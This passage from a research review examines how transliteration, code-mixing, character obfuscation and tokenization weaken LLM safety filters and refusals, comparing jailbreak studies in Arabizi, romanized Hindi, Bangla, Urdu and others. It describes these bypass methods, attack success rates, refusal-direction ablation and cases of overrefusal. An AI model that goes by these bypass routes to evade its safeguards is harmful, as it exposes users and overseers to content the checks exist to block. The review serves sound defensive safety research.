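| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |

Changing the key words reduced accuracy about twice as much as changing the background text. The difference was almost the same after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of altered characters. The models therefore failed mostly because they could no longer recognize the key words, just as a word list fails when it can't match an entry.

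False alarms, by contrast, rose by similar amounts whether only the key words changed (5.1 points) or only the background changed (4.8 points). Strange characters seem to make models more likely to flag harmless text, wherever those characters appear.

Altering both the key words and the background raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. Based on the published averages, the increases from altering each one separately add up to only about 6 points. This is probably because models use unaltered background text to work out an altered word, and lose this help when the background changes too.

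Warning the models about altered characters helped only a little. In a subset of 157 posts whose key words and background had the same number of alterable characters, the warning raised the share of correct labels kept from 83.6% to 84.6% for separated characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for symbols from other scripts. Some models gained more when both the key words and the background were altered. When both contained symbols from other scripts, GPT-5.5 kept 66.7% of its correct labels without the warning and 76.8% with it. In a smaller test on two models, the warning alone worked better than a warning with examples of altered characters.

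Wang and colleagues also showed the same posts as images to the ten models that accept images. For symbols from other scripts, these models kept 80.7% of their correct labels, compared with 76.2% for the twelve models that received text. For separated characters, they kept 78.1%, compared with 83.6% for text. The groups of models differ slightly, but the reversal suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the code points. An image preserves the resemblance between カロ and 加, while text input gives the model two Japanese characters whose code points are unrelated to that of 加.

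Before labelling each post, the models had to write down the text they saw and what they thought it meant. They misread the text in about 25% of evaluations, and in another 12% they read the characters correctly but misunderstood the message. In 33% they recovered the message but still chose the wrong label, so even perfect reading would leave many moderation errors. These shares depend on how closely a transcription must match the text to count as correct, and many of the wrong labels would probably have been wrong for the original post too.

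The best models were almost unaffected. When posts in text form had symbols from other scripts throughout, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 91.5% of its correct labels, while Intern-S1-Pro kept 43.3%. All twelve models tested were general-purpose ones acting as moderators, so the results don't show how a dedicated guard model would perform.

### Korean, Japanese and Thai

Comparable evidence is thinner for other East and Southeast Asian languages. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral Korean sentences using sound-alike spellings, look-alike symbols, transliteration, reordered syllables, altered spacing and decorative symbols. A multilingual toxicity classifier's F1 fell from 79.3 to 56.8 out of 100. Each rewritten sentence combined two to four kinds of change, so the study doesn't isolate the effect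 of spacing.

Its training results bear on the question of scarce data. Further training on ordinary Korean sentences did not help the multilingual classifier with rewritten text, on which it scored 53.7, compared with 95.1 on ordinary text. Two classifiers previously trained only on English did improve on rewritten Korean after the same training, from about 35 to 65.9 and 70.0. Ordinary examples can therefore help a classifier that doesn't know the language, but they don't fully prepare it for altered writing.

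*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) covers typing errors and variants such as full-width Latin letters, which look like ordinary letters with extra space around them. Its test questions cover general knowledge, common sense and Japanese culture, and contain no harmful text. No published experiment seems to pair harmful messages in Thai, Khmer, Lao or Burmese script with romanized versions and compare a filter's verdicts on the two. This gap is serious because the effects of missing word boundaries and scarce data are hardest to tell apart in these languages.

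### Conflicting evidence from Urdu

A study of Urdu appears to contradict the Bangla results. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) found that models more often gave the same verdict on a post and its English translation when the Urdu was in Latin letters than when it was in its usual Perso-Arabic script.

Five language models labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, translated it into English and labelled the translation. Across five datasets, the two labels differed for 15.9% to 31.6% of posts, depending on the model. The models flagged the translation but not the original for 2.4% to 9.9% of posts. These last percentages are shares of all posts, including harmless ones, so they can't be compared with the miss rates for Bangla.

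The finding about Latin letters comes from two of the five datasets. One contains 835 Roman Urdu posts labeled for hate speech. The other contains 989 posts that mix Roman Urdu with English, and Kara-Isitt and colleagues converted its emotion labels into harm labels. They did not give the models the same posts in both scripts, so the difference may come from the posts' topics or from how clear the insults are. They call the result suggestive.

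Stable verdicts can also be wrong. A model that labels every post normal never changes its label, and Command A+ came close to doing this with romanized Bangla. Some of the apparent instability also comes from the translations. On a sample of 125 posts, GPT-4o changed its label for 12.0% when Google Translate produced the English text and for 24.8% when another program, NLLB, did.

Part of the study still helps explain misses. A model has to understand an Urdu post at least partly to translate it, so when it flags its own translation but passes the original, failure to read the script probably doesn't fully explain the miss. However, the translation may sound harsher than the original.

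Studies of refusal also reach different conclusions. *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) describes transliterated and mixed Urdu as a safety risk, whereas *IndicJR* (2026) found that attempts to bypass refusal succeeded less often in romanized Urdu than in Urdu script.

### Possible causes

The paired experiments show that changing only the written form of a text can change a filter's verdict, as long as the rewriting preserves the meaning, but they don't show why. One simple explanation, which can be tested on romanized Bangla, is that models miss more harm when a tokenizer splits the text more finely.

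*5-Dialects-BN* (2026) reports that on Bangla dialects, Qwen3's tokenizer, which PolyGuard-Qwen also uses, produces 1.07 tokens per character in Bangla script and 0.40 in romanized form. At those rates, an average *BanglaShield* prompt would take about 158 tokens in Bangla script and 64 in Latin letters. Yet PolyGuard missed nearly twice as many prompts in romanized form as in Bangla script. Finer splitting can't explain this increase, because the romanized text has fewer tokens. Those tokens may still be less useful, for instance if they are fragments of English words unrelated to the Bangla meaning.

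Romanization can also remove information. It often spells several Bangla consonants with the same *s* and does not distinguish some long and short vowels. In *5-Dialects-BN*, a program used fixed rules to convert romanized text back to Bangla script, but this recovered almost none of the lost performance. The paper concludes that romanization had destroyed information. However, between 14% and 21% of the characters in the restored text given to the models were wrong. A person might use context to choose the right spelling where fixed rules cannot, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a better model could too.

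Another possible cause is unfamiliarity with the written form, which would also affect tasks other than safety filtering. *Script Gap* (2025) gave five models the same health messages in native Indian scripts and in Latin letters. The task did not involve detecting harm, yet the models' average F1 was 5.4 points lower for the romanized messages.

*Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026), a study of Punjabi, also points towards unfamiliarity as the cause. It compares ten models that accept text and images on 375 questions in Gurmukhi, Perso-Arabic and Latin script. The most consistent difference was that models did worse in Perso-Arabic than in Gurmukhi. Letters-only tokenizers cut Gurmukhi at every vowel sign but leave everyday Perso-Arabic text almost intact, so if those cuts were the main problem, models should have done worse in Gurmukhi. The paper attributes the difference to a shortage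 of training text in the Perso-Arabic script.

Serbian would allow a cleaner comparison for safety filters because people use its Latin and Cyrillic scripts about equally often, and switching scripts leaves the words and spaces unchanged. If a filter missed more harmful text in one script, scarce training text would be a less likely explanation than it is for romanized Bangla. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian to compare models' internal representations, but not their safety verdicts.

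None of these experiments isolates the effect of missing spaces between words. Bangla has spaces in both its native and romanized forms, and the Chinese posts have none before or after the characters change. Habib and colleagues altered the spacing, but they put spaces inside words. A more direct test would give a guard model the same harmful Thai or Khmer messages with and without spaces between words, and harmless messages in both versions to measure false alarms.

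## Experiments on whether models refuse transliterated and mixed-language requests

When a safety filter misses a harmful request, the chatbot behind it can still refuse. To test this, researchers send a model the same request in several written forms and classify the replies. Open models refuse far fewer requests when the text is romanized, but many of their replies are unrelated to the request. Studies that count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack therefore report much higher success rates than studies that count only harmful answers.

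### Studies from 2023 and 2024

The first studies changed the language rather than the script. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a standard English test set, into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. Their headline success rate of 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of four languages with little training text. The individual rates were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani, compared with 1% for English. They separately labelled about two-thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani as unclear. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request.

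Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 requests into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the requests in languages with plenty of training text and to 10.2% in languages with little. The researchers classified irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from unsafe ones.

Romanization came next. Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, wrote the AdvBench requests in Arabic script and three Latin-letter forms, then labelled every reply by hand. All figures are percentages:

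| Model | Written form | Refused | Only translated | Misunderstood | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Arabic script | 95.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | Arabizi with numerals | 17.1 | 18.5 | 61.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | Arabizi without numerals | 32.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | Accented transliteration | 35.8 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Arabic script | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
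| Claude 3 Sonnet | Arabizi with numerals | 44.8 | 1.4 | 52.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Arabizi without numerals | 60.8 | 1.7 | 32.9 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Accented transliteration | 90.2 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 |

GPT-4 failed to refuse 83% of the requests in Arabizi with numerals, but gave an unsafe answer to only 3.5%. When the text was easier for the models to read, they misunderstood fewer requests, and GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers while Claude mostly refused more often.

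A model can refuse a request without recognizing that it is harmful. At least 14% of Claude's refusals of transliterated requests cited copyright, although the requests were unrelated to it. When Al Ghanim and colleagues asked in transliterated Arabic for a blog post about friendship and love, Claude again said that it could not reproduce copyrighted material.

Developers have since replaced all these models. Newer studies compare several kinds of rewriting on the same requests and examine the internals of open models to find where refusal fails.

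### Eighteen languages and four kinds of rewriting

In July 2026 Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, published tests of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They took 385 AdvBench requests, wrote a harmless counterpart for each, and rewrote both in 18 languages in four ways:

- **Translation** puts the whole request into the other language.
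- **Code-mixing** translates only the words that differ between the harmful and the harmless version. One harmless request becomes "Write a letter 励ます平和そしてサポト向かって a specific group or individual", where the Japanese words mean "encouraging peace and support toward" and keep their English order.
- **Transliteration** translates the request and then changes its script.
- **Repeated translation** goes into the other language, back to English and out again, which makes the wording drift.

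For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, transliteration usually had the largest effect. Aya's attack success rate for Korean was 14% after translation, 51% after repeated translation and 98% after transliteration. Llama's rates for Hindi were 15%, 48% and 99%. Code-mixing worked in all four groups of languages, from those with the most training text to those with the least. In the group with the least, Llama's code-mixing rates were 82% for Yoruba, 85% for Zulu and 46% for Guaraní.

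Transliterated French had a success rate of zero, but that result isn't evidence about romanization, because French already uses Latin letters. The program instead converted it to Cyrillic letter by letter, including silent letters, so *une lettre* ("a letter") became *уне леттре*. French speakers don't write this way, so a model is unlikely to have learned it.

The results for Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic are harder to explain. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, so romanizing them should change little beyond the accents. Yet Qwen's success rate was 75% for translated Yoruba and 90% for translated Gaelic, and zero for both after transliteration. Ifebi and colleagues attribute such contrasts to script, but script can't be the cause if it stayed the same. An error in the rewriting or scoring seems more likely. Their figures for Aya also conflict. They class Aya as compliant in 95% of the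 20 combinations of language and rewriting in the lowest group, which allows only one exception, but its transliteration rates for Yoruba and Gaelic are both zero. I would therefore trust the high rates for Korean and Hindi more than the zeros.

The high rates also depend on the scoring. Ifebi and colleagues translated each reply into English and gave it to WildGuard, a guard model. Every reply that WildGuard did not label a refusal counted as a successful attack. Beforehand, a program removed replies that were shorter than 20 characters, contained many invalid characters or were in an unexpected language. Almost no replies failed this check, and they conclude that the success rates reflect real safety failures.

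That does not follow, because the check tests only the language of a reply, not its subject. A fluent Korean paragraph about gardening would count as a success.

### A harm signal too weak to cause refusal

While a model reads a request, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists for requests the model refused and for requests it answered. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction. The score of a new request is

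score = *h* · *r*

where *h* is the internal list for the request and *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. In this simplified picture, the model refuses when the score passes a threshold.

Ifebi and colleagues argue that harmful requests in many languages stay below the threshold even though the model represents the harm internally. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using only the internal lists. The classifiers worked well in the three higher groups of languages, including languages in which the models often complied. They did worse in the lowest group. For Yoruba and Zulu, their accuracy was close to chance in the models' later layers, so the harm signal seems to be missing there.

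They have less evidence for their explanations of the other rewritings. They argue that romanization erases the harm signal and that code-mixing interferes with the model's ability to identify the language. But their main internal measurements used only translated requests, and they did not intervene in the models to test cause and effect.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, did intervene on the models' internal lists of numbers, using translated requests in 23 languages and three models of similar size. They used a closely related harmfulness direction, the difference between the average lists for harmful and harmless requests. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two. Adding it restored many refusals in languages with little training text, but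 this required a larger amount than in well-resourced languages.

Suppose harmful English requests score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses requests that score 6 or more. If harmful Khmer requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the scores still separate the two, but the model refuses neither. Aziz and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Some requests still went unrefused after they added the direction, so low scores are only part of the explanation.

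Missing word boundaries can't fully explain why the models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less text. The models refused 87.9% of these requests in the ten languages with the most text, 78.9% in seven with less, and 43.9% in the six with the least. Chinese and Japanese, which are written without word boundaries, are in the top group, and Thai, which also lacks them, is in the middle one. The lowest group has two such languages, Burmese and Khmer, and four whose writers mark word boundaries: Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. Even if the models had refused nothing in Burmese and Khmer, the refusal rate for the other four would average only 66%, far below the top group's.

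### What models write when they don't refuse

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, sorted the replies instead of counting only refusals. The study covers ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model received 200 AdvBench requests in six written forms, which makes 12,000 replies. The six forms are three pairs, and each rewriting tests a different explanation:

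- Arabizi is a form that people really use, but a model may fail on it because it has seen too little of it.
- ITRANS writes Devanagari with ordinary keyboard characters by a fixed scheme. A model could in principle work out the Hindi from the scheme alone.
- Leetspeak replaces some letters with digits, as in *h3ll0*. A model that fails here can't be failing for lack of English.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put each reply into one of four groups. These are the averages over the ten models, in percent:

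| Reply | Arabic script | Arabizi | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in ITRANS | English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 93.2 | 25.4 | 92.5 | 31.8 | 98.0 | 47.8 |
| On topic | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Off topic | 1.2 | 64.2 | 1.4 | 57.5 | 0.1 | 51.8 |
| Unusable | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Refusals fell by 68 points when requests were in Arabizi instead of Arabic script, but on-topic replies did not increase. Off-topic text replaced most refusals in all three rewritings.

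An on-topic reply can be harmless, such as a warning about the danger of what the user asked for, so a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked all 548 on-topic replies for specific, usable harmful content. It found such content in 116, or 1.0% of the 12,000. The published rates for each model imply that 50 of these 116 replies answered rewritten requests (15 in Arabizi, 34 in ITRANS and 1 in leetspeak) and 66 answered requests in the original script. By this measure, rewriting a request did not make the ten models more dangerous on average. Romanization also hardly changed average harmful compliance in Kabir and colleagues' Bangla experiment.

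### Whether the models can read the text

Off-topic replies suggest that the models can't read romanized text. Bin Safi tested this in two ways that did not allow the models to refuse.

In one test, six models had to convert requests from ITRANS back into their native script. Each request had a known correct conversion, so a program could compare the characters. Five of the six models produced text with a similarity of at least 0.5, on a scale up to 1, for more than 97% of the requests. Their average similarity scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. However, a model can convert letters without understanding the words.

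The other test was multiple choice. A model was given the rewritten request and four possible meanings. The three wrong ones were the requests most similar to the right one in wording and length. Bin Safi recorded which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so the model never wrote a reply. Each question appeared four times with the right answer in a different position, because small models tend to favour one letter whatever the question. Results did not count if the model couldn't pick out an exact copy of the text, which excluded 6 of 18 combinations of model and rewriting.

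Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests when the options were in Arabic script, and for 56.5% when they were in English, where it couldn't match letters or sounds. When given the same requests as ordinary prompts, it engaged with only 4% of them, either by refusing or by addressing the request. Bin Safi found that in every valid combination, models recognized the meaning more often than they engaged with it.

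That comparison is too generous, because guessing alone gives 25% on a test with four options. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest,

*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

With this correction, Qwen3-4B's score for identifying meanings is 42% when the options are in English, still ten times its engagement rate. For Llama-3.1-8B on ITRANS with English options, the correction lowers the score from 47% to 29%, slightly below the 32% of requests it engaged with. The gap remains in 21 of the 22 valid combinations, though it is small in some.

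Recognizing a request did not usually lead to refusal. The models refused 18% of the rewritten requests they had recognized and 8% of the others. Bin Safi argues that models can work out the meaning when asked to, but often don't when they simply answer. Most models refused more often when told to decode the text first, which supports this explanation. However, the multiple-choice test may overstate the models' understanding, since picking the best of four meanings is easier than working one out unaided. Bin Safi also notes that the internal information models use in the test may differ from the information that causes refusals.

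### The same replies under different definitions

*Minionese* reports success rates of up to 100% and Bin Safi reports harmful answers to 1% of requests, which look like opposite findings. Both studies used AdvBench, and both tested Llama-3.1-8B on romanized Hindi. The table puts their results beside the earlier ones for GPT-4:

| Test | Not refused | On topic | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ifebi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, romanized Hindi | 99% | not reported | not reported |
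| Bin Safi, Llama-3.1-8B, Hindi in ITRANS | 91% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
| Bin Safi, ten models, Arabizi | 74.6% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Al Ghanim and colleagues, GPT-4, Arabizi with numerals | 82.9% | not reported | 3.5% |

Under the *Minionese* rule, Bin Safi's results for Llama would give a success rate of about 91%, close to the 99% that Ifebi and colleagues measured. The two studies therefore found mostly similar behavior but classified it differently. Excluding all the unusable Arabizi replies from Bin Safi's count would lower the share without a refusal only from 74.6% to about 73%.

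Bin Safi's low harm figures may understate harm because the replies stopped after 96 tokens, compared with 512 in *Minionese*, and a model may write a general introduction before anything usable. 96 tokens can also hold less text in Arabic or Devanagari than in English. Bin Safi repeated part of the experiment with a 256-token limit and found specific harmful content in 11 of 750 replies to rewritten requests (1.5%). But that check covered only five models and left out Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest harm rate of any model on a rewritten form.

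Refusals are also worth counting because judges agree on them. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges in a pilot study. The judges agreed on at least 98% of their refusal labels, but one found unsafe content in 6.4% of Gemini's replies and the other in 17.4% of the same replies. A harm rate from a single judge could easily be off by a factor of two or three, though that error is still small compared with the gap between 91% and 4.5%.

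An off-topic reply gives the attacker nothing, which a success rate of 99% doesn't show. It still isn't safe in every sense, because the model hasn't properly refused and would probably give an equally useless answer to a harmless request in the same script.

### Models that read romanized text well

If misreading prevents most harmful answers, models that read better could be more dangerous. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model Bin Safi tested, read Arabizi best. It had the highest rate of harmful answers in Arabizi, 4.0%, but also the highest refusal rate, 74%. It refused about 84% of the Arabizi requests it engaged with at all, compared with 97% of all requests in Arabic script. Better reading therefore restored most of the refusals, but not all.

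The mechanism of refusal may also change with how well a model understands the text. When Bin Safi removed the refusal direction for Arabic from Gemma-2-9B, the model complied with all 17 of the Arabizi requests it had refused in the test. The same model reads leetspeak much better, and removing the English direction reversed only 12 of 41 leetspeak refusals. Refusals of well-understood rewritten text seem to depend partly on something other than this direction, so findings from models that understand such text poorly may not apply to models that understand it well.

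*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar risk in models that accept both text and images. It uses the term "safety-by-failure" for a model that looks safe because it doesn't understand the request. One model, PALO, seemed safest in Bengali and Urdu, but Qwen3-VL gave unsafe replies in those languages. Bin Safi disputes that models can't understand such requests, at least for romanized text. On either account, testing a model that reads the text poorly can miss a danger in a model that reads it better.

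Weak understanding can also make the answers less harmful. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports on requests hidden in long role-play instructions. When the models did not refuse, Llama-3.1-8B's replies scored 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English and 51 in other languages, while Qwen2.5-7B's scored 73 and 55. The models also refused more of these requests in several languages than in English, by as much as 41 percentage points in Bengali. The harm scores were lower outside English partly because a 768-token limit cut off more replies in non-Latin scripts. The paper recommends reporting results for role-play and direct requests separately, because a model may handle a plain request in Bengali well but fail to follow a long fictional set-up.

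### Lower success rates in *IndicJR*

*IndicJR* seems to contradict the other studies, because its attacks on twelve models succeeded less often after romanization. The average success rate across twelve South Asian languages was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in romanized text and 48.8% when lines alternated between the two scripts. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, most in Urdu (from 80.0% to 36.9%) and least in Tamil (from 67.9% to 44.8%).

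The difference lies in what the test measures. It wraps harmless Wikipedia passages in instructions of the kind attackers use, such as an order to ignore earlier rules. The model has to state in a fixed machine-readable format whether it will refuse, comply or abstain, and "comply" counts as a successful attack. In one example, a model received an Odia text about doors with an order to answer in a particular layout. It complied, and this counted as a successful attack although no harmful answer was possible.

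A reply that breaks the required format counts as abstaining, so garbled answers lower the attack success rate. Lower success on romanized text may therefore reflect difficulty processing the text as much as caution. Refusals are also hard to interpret in this format, since GPT-4o refused 65% of the harmless tasks without attack wording. When *IndicJR* let models answer freely, nearly every attack on a harmless task was counted as a success, because any reply without a refusal phrase qualified.

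The effect also varied widely between models. Romanization lowered the rate by 64 points for Gemma 2 9B and 9 points for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages. *IndicJR* links the drop to tokenization, but the correlations are only about 0.3, which would account for about a tenth of the variation.

*IndicJR* therefore shows that written form changes how models follow instructions in a strict format. Its romanized results don't show that romanized harmful requests are safer, and they don't conflict with the loss of refusals that both Ifebi and colleagues and Bin Safi measured.

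### Newer models

Tests on more recent models mostly use translated or mixed-language requests rather than romanized ones. Zhou and colleagues tested four commercial or recently released models in October 2026. They divided each harmful request into the phrase that asks for something and the phrase that describes the harmful act, and wrote each phrase in English, Chinese or Spanish. The connecting words stayed in English. With a harmless request, the two ways of mixing in Spanish look like this:

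| Translated part | Request |
|---|---|
| The asking phrase | Escribe instrucciones for baking bread |
| The content | Write instructions for hornear pan |

GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the 190 requests in each of the nine combinations. Mistral Small 4 refused 88.4% when everything was in English and between 73.7% and 88.4% across the combinations. Its refusal rate was 13.7 points lower when only the content was in Spanish than when only the asking phrase was in Spanish. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the difference was about 5 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

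A natural explanation is that the content contains the harmful words, which a model has to recognize. Another possibility is that the content is longer, about 14 characters in Chinese compared with 6 for the asking phrase, so translating it changes the language of more of the request. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

The replies also confirm that refusals and unsafe answers should be counted separately, though here they changed together. Gemini gave unsafe answers to 9.6% of requests with Spanish content and 3.7% of those with a Spanish asking phrase. The main judge rated only five of GPT-5.4-mini's 2,691 replies unsafe.

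Some recent open models rarely comply with harmful requests that have been fully translated. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports unsafe compliance rates near or below 1% for Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both in English and in translation. GPT-OSS-20B also refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, so part of its safety comes from refusing too much. Qwen3.5-27B largely avoided this problem on one of the test sets.

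Spoken requests offer another comparison because they have no spelling or script. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested audio-input models on requests that switch between English and another language. Refusals fell from 81.5% to 79.3%, while evasive replies rose from 2.0% to 3.7% and successful attacks from 16.4% to 17.0%. Again, most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. The effect is much smaller than in *Minionese*, but the models, requests and scoring all differ, so the comparison can't show how much spelling and script contribute to the safety failures in text.

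These results suggest that high attack success rates on small open models overstate the risk in a model like GPT-5.4-mini. They don't show how well models refuse romanized requests, because English, Chinese and Spanish all have standard spellings and plenty of training text. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in those languages may still fail to refuse them in Arabizi, where the same word can be spelled in many ways.

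## Tests of whether tokenization causes the failures

Filters and chatbots handle some written forms worse than others, and tokenizers split many of those forms in odd ways. The claim that tokenization causes the failures has three steps:

1. The tokenizer splits unfamiliar writing into unusual tokens.
2. These tokens carry a weaker signal of harm than the usual ones.
3. The filter misses the text because the signal is too weak.

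There is good evidence for the first step, since no token can cross a pre-tokenizer's cut and many tokenizers cut at every vowel sign. Unusual doesn't have to mean numerous, though. Romanized Bangla probably takes fewer tokens than Bangla script, yet PolyGuard misses far more of it. The other two steps are harder to test, because several other causes would produce the same misses:

| Suspected cause | What should reduce the misses |
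|---|---|
| Token splits | a different tokenizer, with the same training text |
| Scarce data | more training text in the language, with the same tokenizer |
| Unfamiliar spelling | the usual spelling, with the same number of tokens |
| Failure to read | a model that understands the language better |
| Badly placed threshold | a different cut-off between safe and harmful, with the same scores |

The causes also overlap. For example, a spelling is unfamiliar to a model when it is rare in the training data. The causes are hard to vary one at a time because almost any change to a text changes its tokens.

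### Respelled Hindi-English text

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, make the most direct case for the claim. They tested four models on 460 harmful prompts in English, in a mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters, and in a version of that mix with some words respelled by sound. People use such spellings in ordinary messages too, such as *dezain* for "design". GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was harmful and whether the replies that weren't refusals were relevant. All figures are percentages:

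| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, mixed | Harmful, respelled | Relevant, English | Relevant, respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 34 | 63 | 99 | 95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24 | 65 | 55 | 98 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 74 | 68 | 99 | 74 |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 gave harmful replies far more often when prompts were respelled, and when they didn't refuse, they nearly always stayed on topic. They could evidently read the text, so failure to read doesn't explain their results. In Bin Safi's tests of romanized Arabic and Hindi, by contrast, models that didn't refuse mostly wrote about something else. Failure to read may explain part of the results for Gemma and Mistral, whose replies to respelled prompts were less relevant and less often harmful than those to the ordinary mix.

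OpenAI's moderation service, a separate filter, flagged about 61% of the 460 English prompts and 7.4% of their mixed-language, respelled versions. Aswal and Jaiswal give no figure for mixed-language prompts without respelling, so the effects of the two changes on the filter can't be separated. Mixing the languages accounted for over a third of the rise in harmful replies from GPT-4o mini and half of the rise from Llama 3. If the moderation service reacts similarly, a good part of its drop comes from mixing the languages.

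To find the cause, Aswal and Jaiswal calculated attribution scores for the tokens in Llama 3's prompts. These scores estimate how much each token pushes the model towards a refusal. In the English and mixed prompts, the words that named the harm had high scores in the early layers, and some kept them up to the 16th of the model's 32 layers. In the respelled prompts, those words were split into fragments, which had low scores. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that the split prevents the words from triggering a refusal.

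However, they analysed only a small set of prompts, and chose ones for which respelling had already raised the rate of harmful replies. Their plots also leave out every token with a score between −0.2 and 0.2. A word that scores 0.6 as one token would appear, but five fragments that score 0.12 each would not, although the total is the same. In the published example, the respelled version also replaces several English words, including one that names the harm, with Hindi words, so the lower scores may come partly from translation.

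Aswal and Jaiswal also trained probes, simple classifiers that use the internal numbers of one layer, to separate harmful from harmless English prompts. They then applied the probes unchanged to respelled prompts. On English, the probes were about 99% accurate at every layer. On respelled text, they were about 50% accurate at the input, 99% in layers 7 to 17, and 50% again from layer 24.

This makes the simplest version of the second step unlikely for Llama 3. The fragments seem to carry a weak signal at the input, but by the seventh layer the model has recovered the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the failure starts in later layers. Mehta and colleagues similarly found that models reassemble a split name.

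The probes may have learned something other than harm, because the harmless prompts came from a general-purpose collection and probably cover different topics than the harmful ones. An accuracy of 50% is also ambiguous, because a probe could get it either by guessing or by placing every respelled prompt on the same side of its threshold. In the second case, the signal could still be present.

Aswal and Jaiswal tried to restore refusal without using labelled examples of it. They kept the layers up to the 17th fixed and trained the later ones to give the same output for a respelled prompt as for its English version. They also trained these layers to make the model's internal representations of the two versions similar. On 521 other respelled prompts, the rate of harmful replies fell from 46% to 22%. Training only to match the outputs lowered it to 19%. Training only to match the internal representations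 lowered it to 40% and made most of the answers irrelevant.

Harmful replies fell by more than half after the model was trained on respelled text, even though the tokenizer stayed the same and still split the words into fragments. The fragments alone therefore don't determine whether the model refuses. Aswal and Jaiswal suggest that models see informal spelling in their general training but hardly any in their safety training. That explanation fits the result well, and better than their other conclusion, that the tokenizer is the root of the problem.

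Respelling also makes a text less familiar. Aswal and Jaiswal measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly. GPT-2's perplexity was 23 on the English prompts and 420 on the respelled ones, though part of the increase comes from the Hindi. Harmless prompts in the respelled form scored 440, so GPT-2 predicted this kind of writing poorly whatever its subject. A new spelling always changes the tokens too, so this experiment can't show whether the unfamiliar spelling or the new tokens weaken refusal.

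### Changing the tokens but not the spelling

Separating these causes requires changing a word's tokens without changing its letters. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much more probability a model gives to a word, or part of a word, when its tokenizer has a single token for it instead of two. The method doesn't require training two versions of each model.

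Lesci and colleagues tested whether having its own token affects the probability a model gives a word. Simply comparing words that have their own token with words that don't would be misleading, because tokenizers give single tokens to frequent words, which models predict better anyway. The study instead relied on how tokenizers build their vocabularies, adding entries one at a time and stopping at an arbitrary size, such as 32,000. The 31,990th entry and the one that would have been 32,010th are about equally useful, but only the first gets a token. The researchers compared candidates on either side of the cut-off and measured the jump in probability there.

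In a model with 57 million parameters, text just inside the vocabulary had an average natural log probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for text just outside it. The model therefore gave about 18 times as much probability to text that had its own token. In the largest model, with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. The effect was nearly the same in a model with 340 million parameters, so it may not disappear with size. It also grew during most of the training.

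These results show that splitting a word can affect a model even when the spelling and its frequency are nearly the same, but not how much it affects a guard. The models were small and trained on English, and the comparison was between one token and two, whereas an Odia word can take more than fifteen. Lesci and colleagues also measured how readily a model predicts a word, but a guard has to recognize a word someone else has written, which may be easier.

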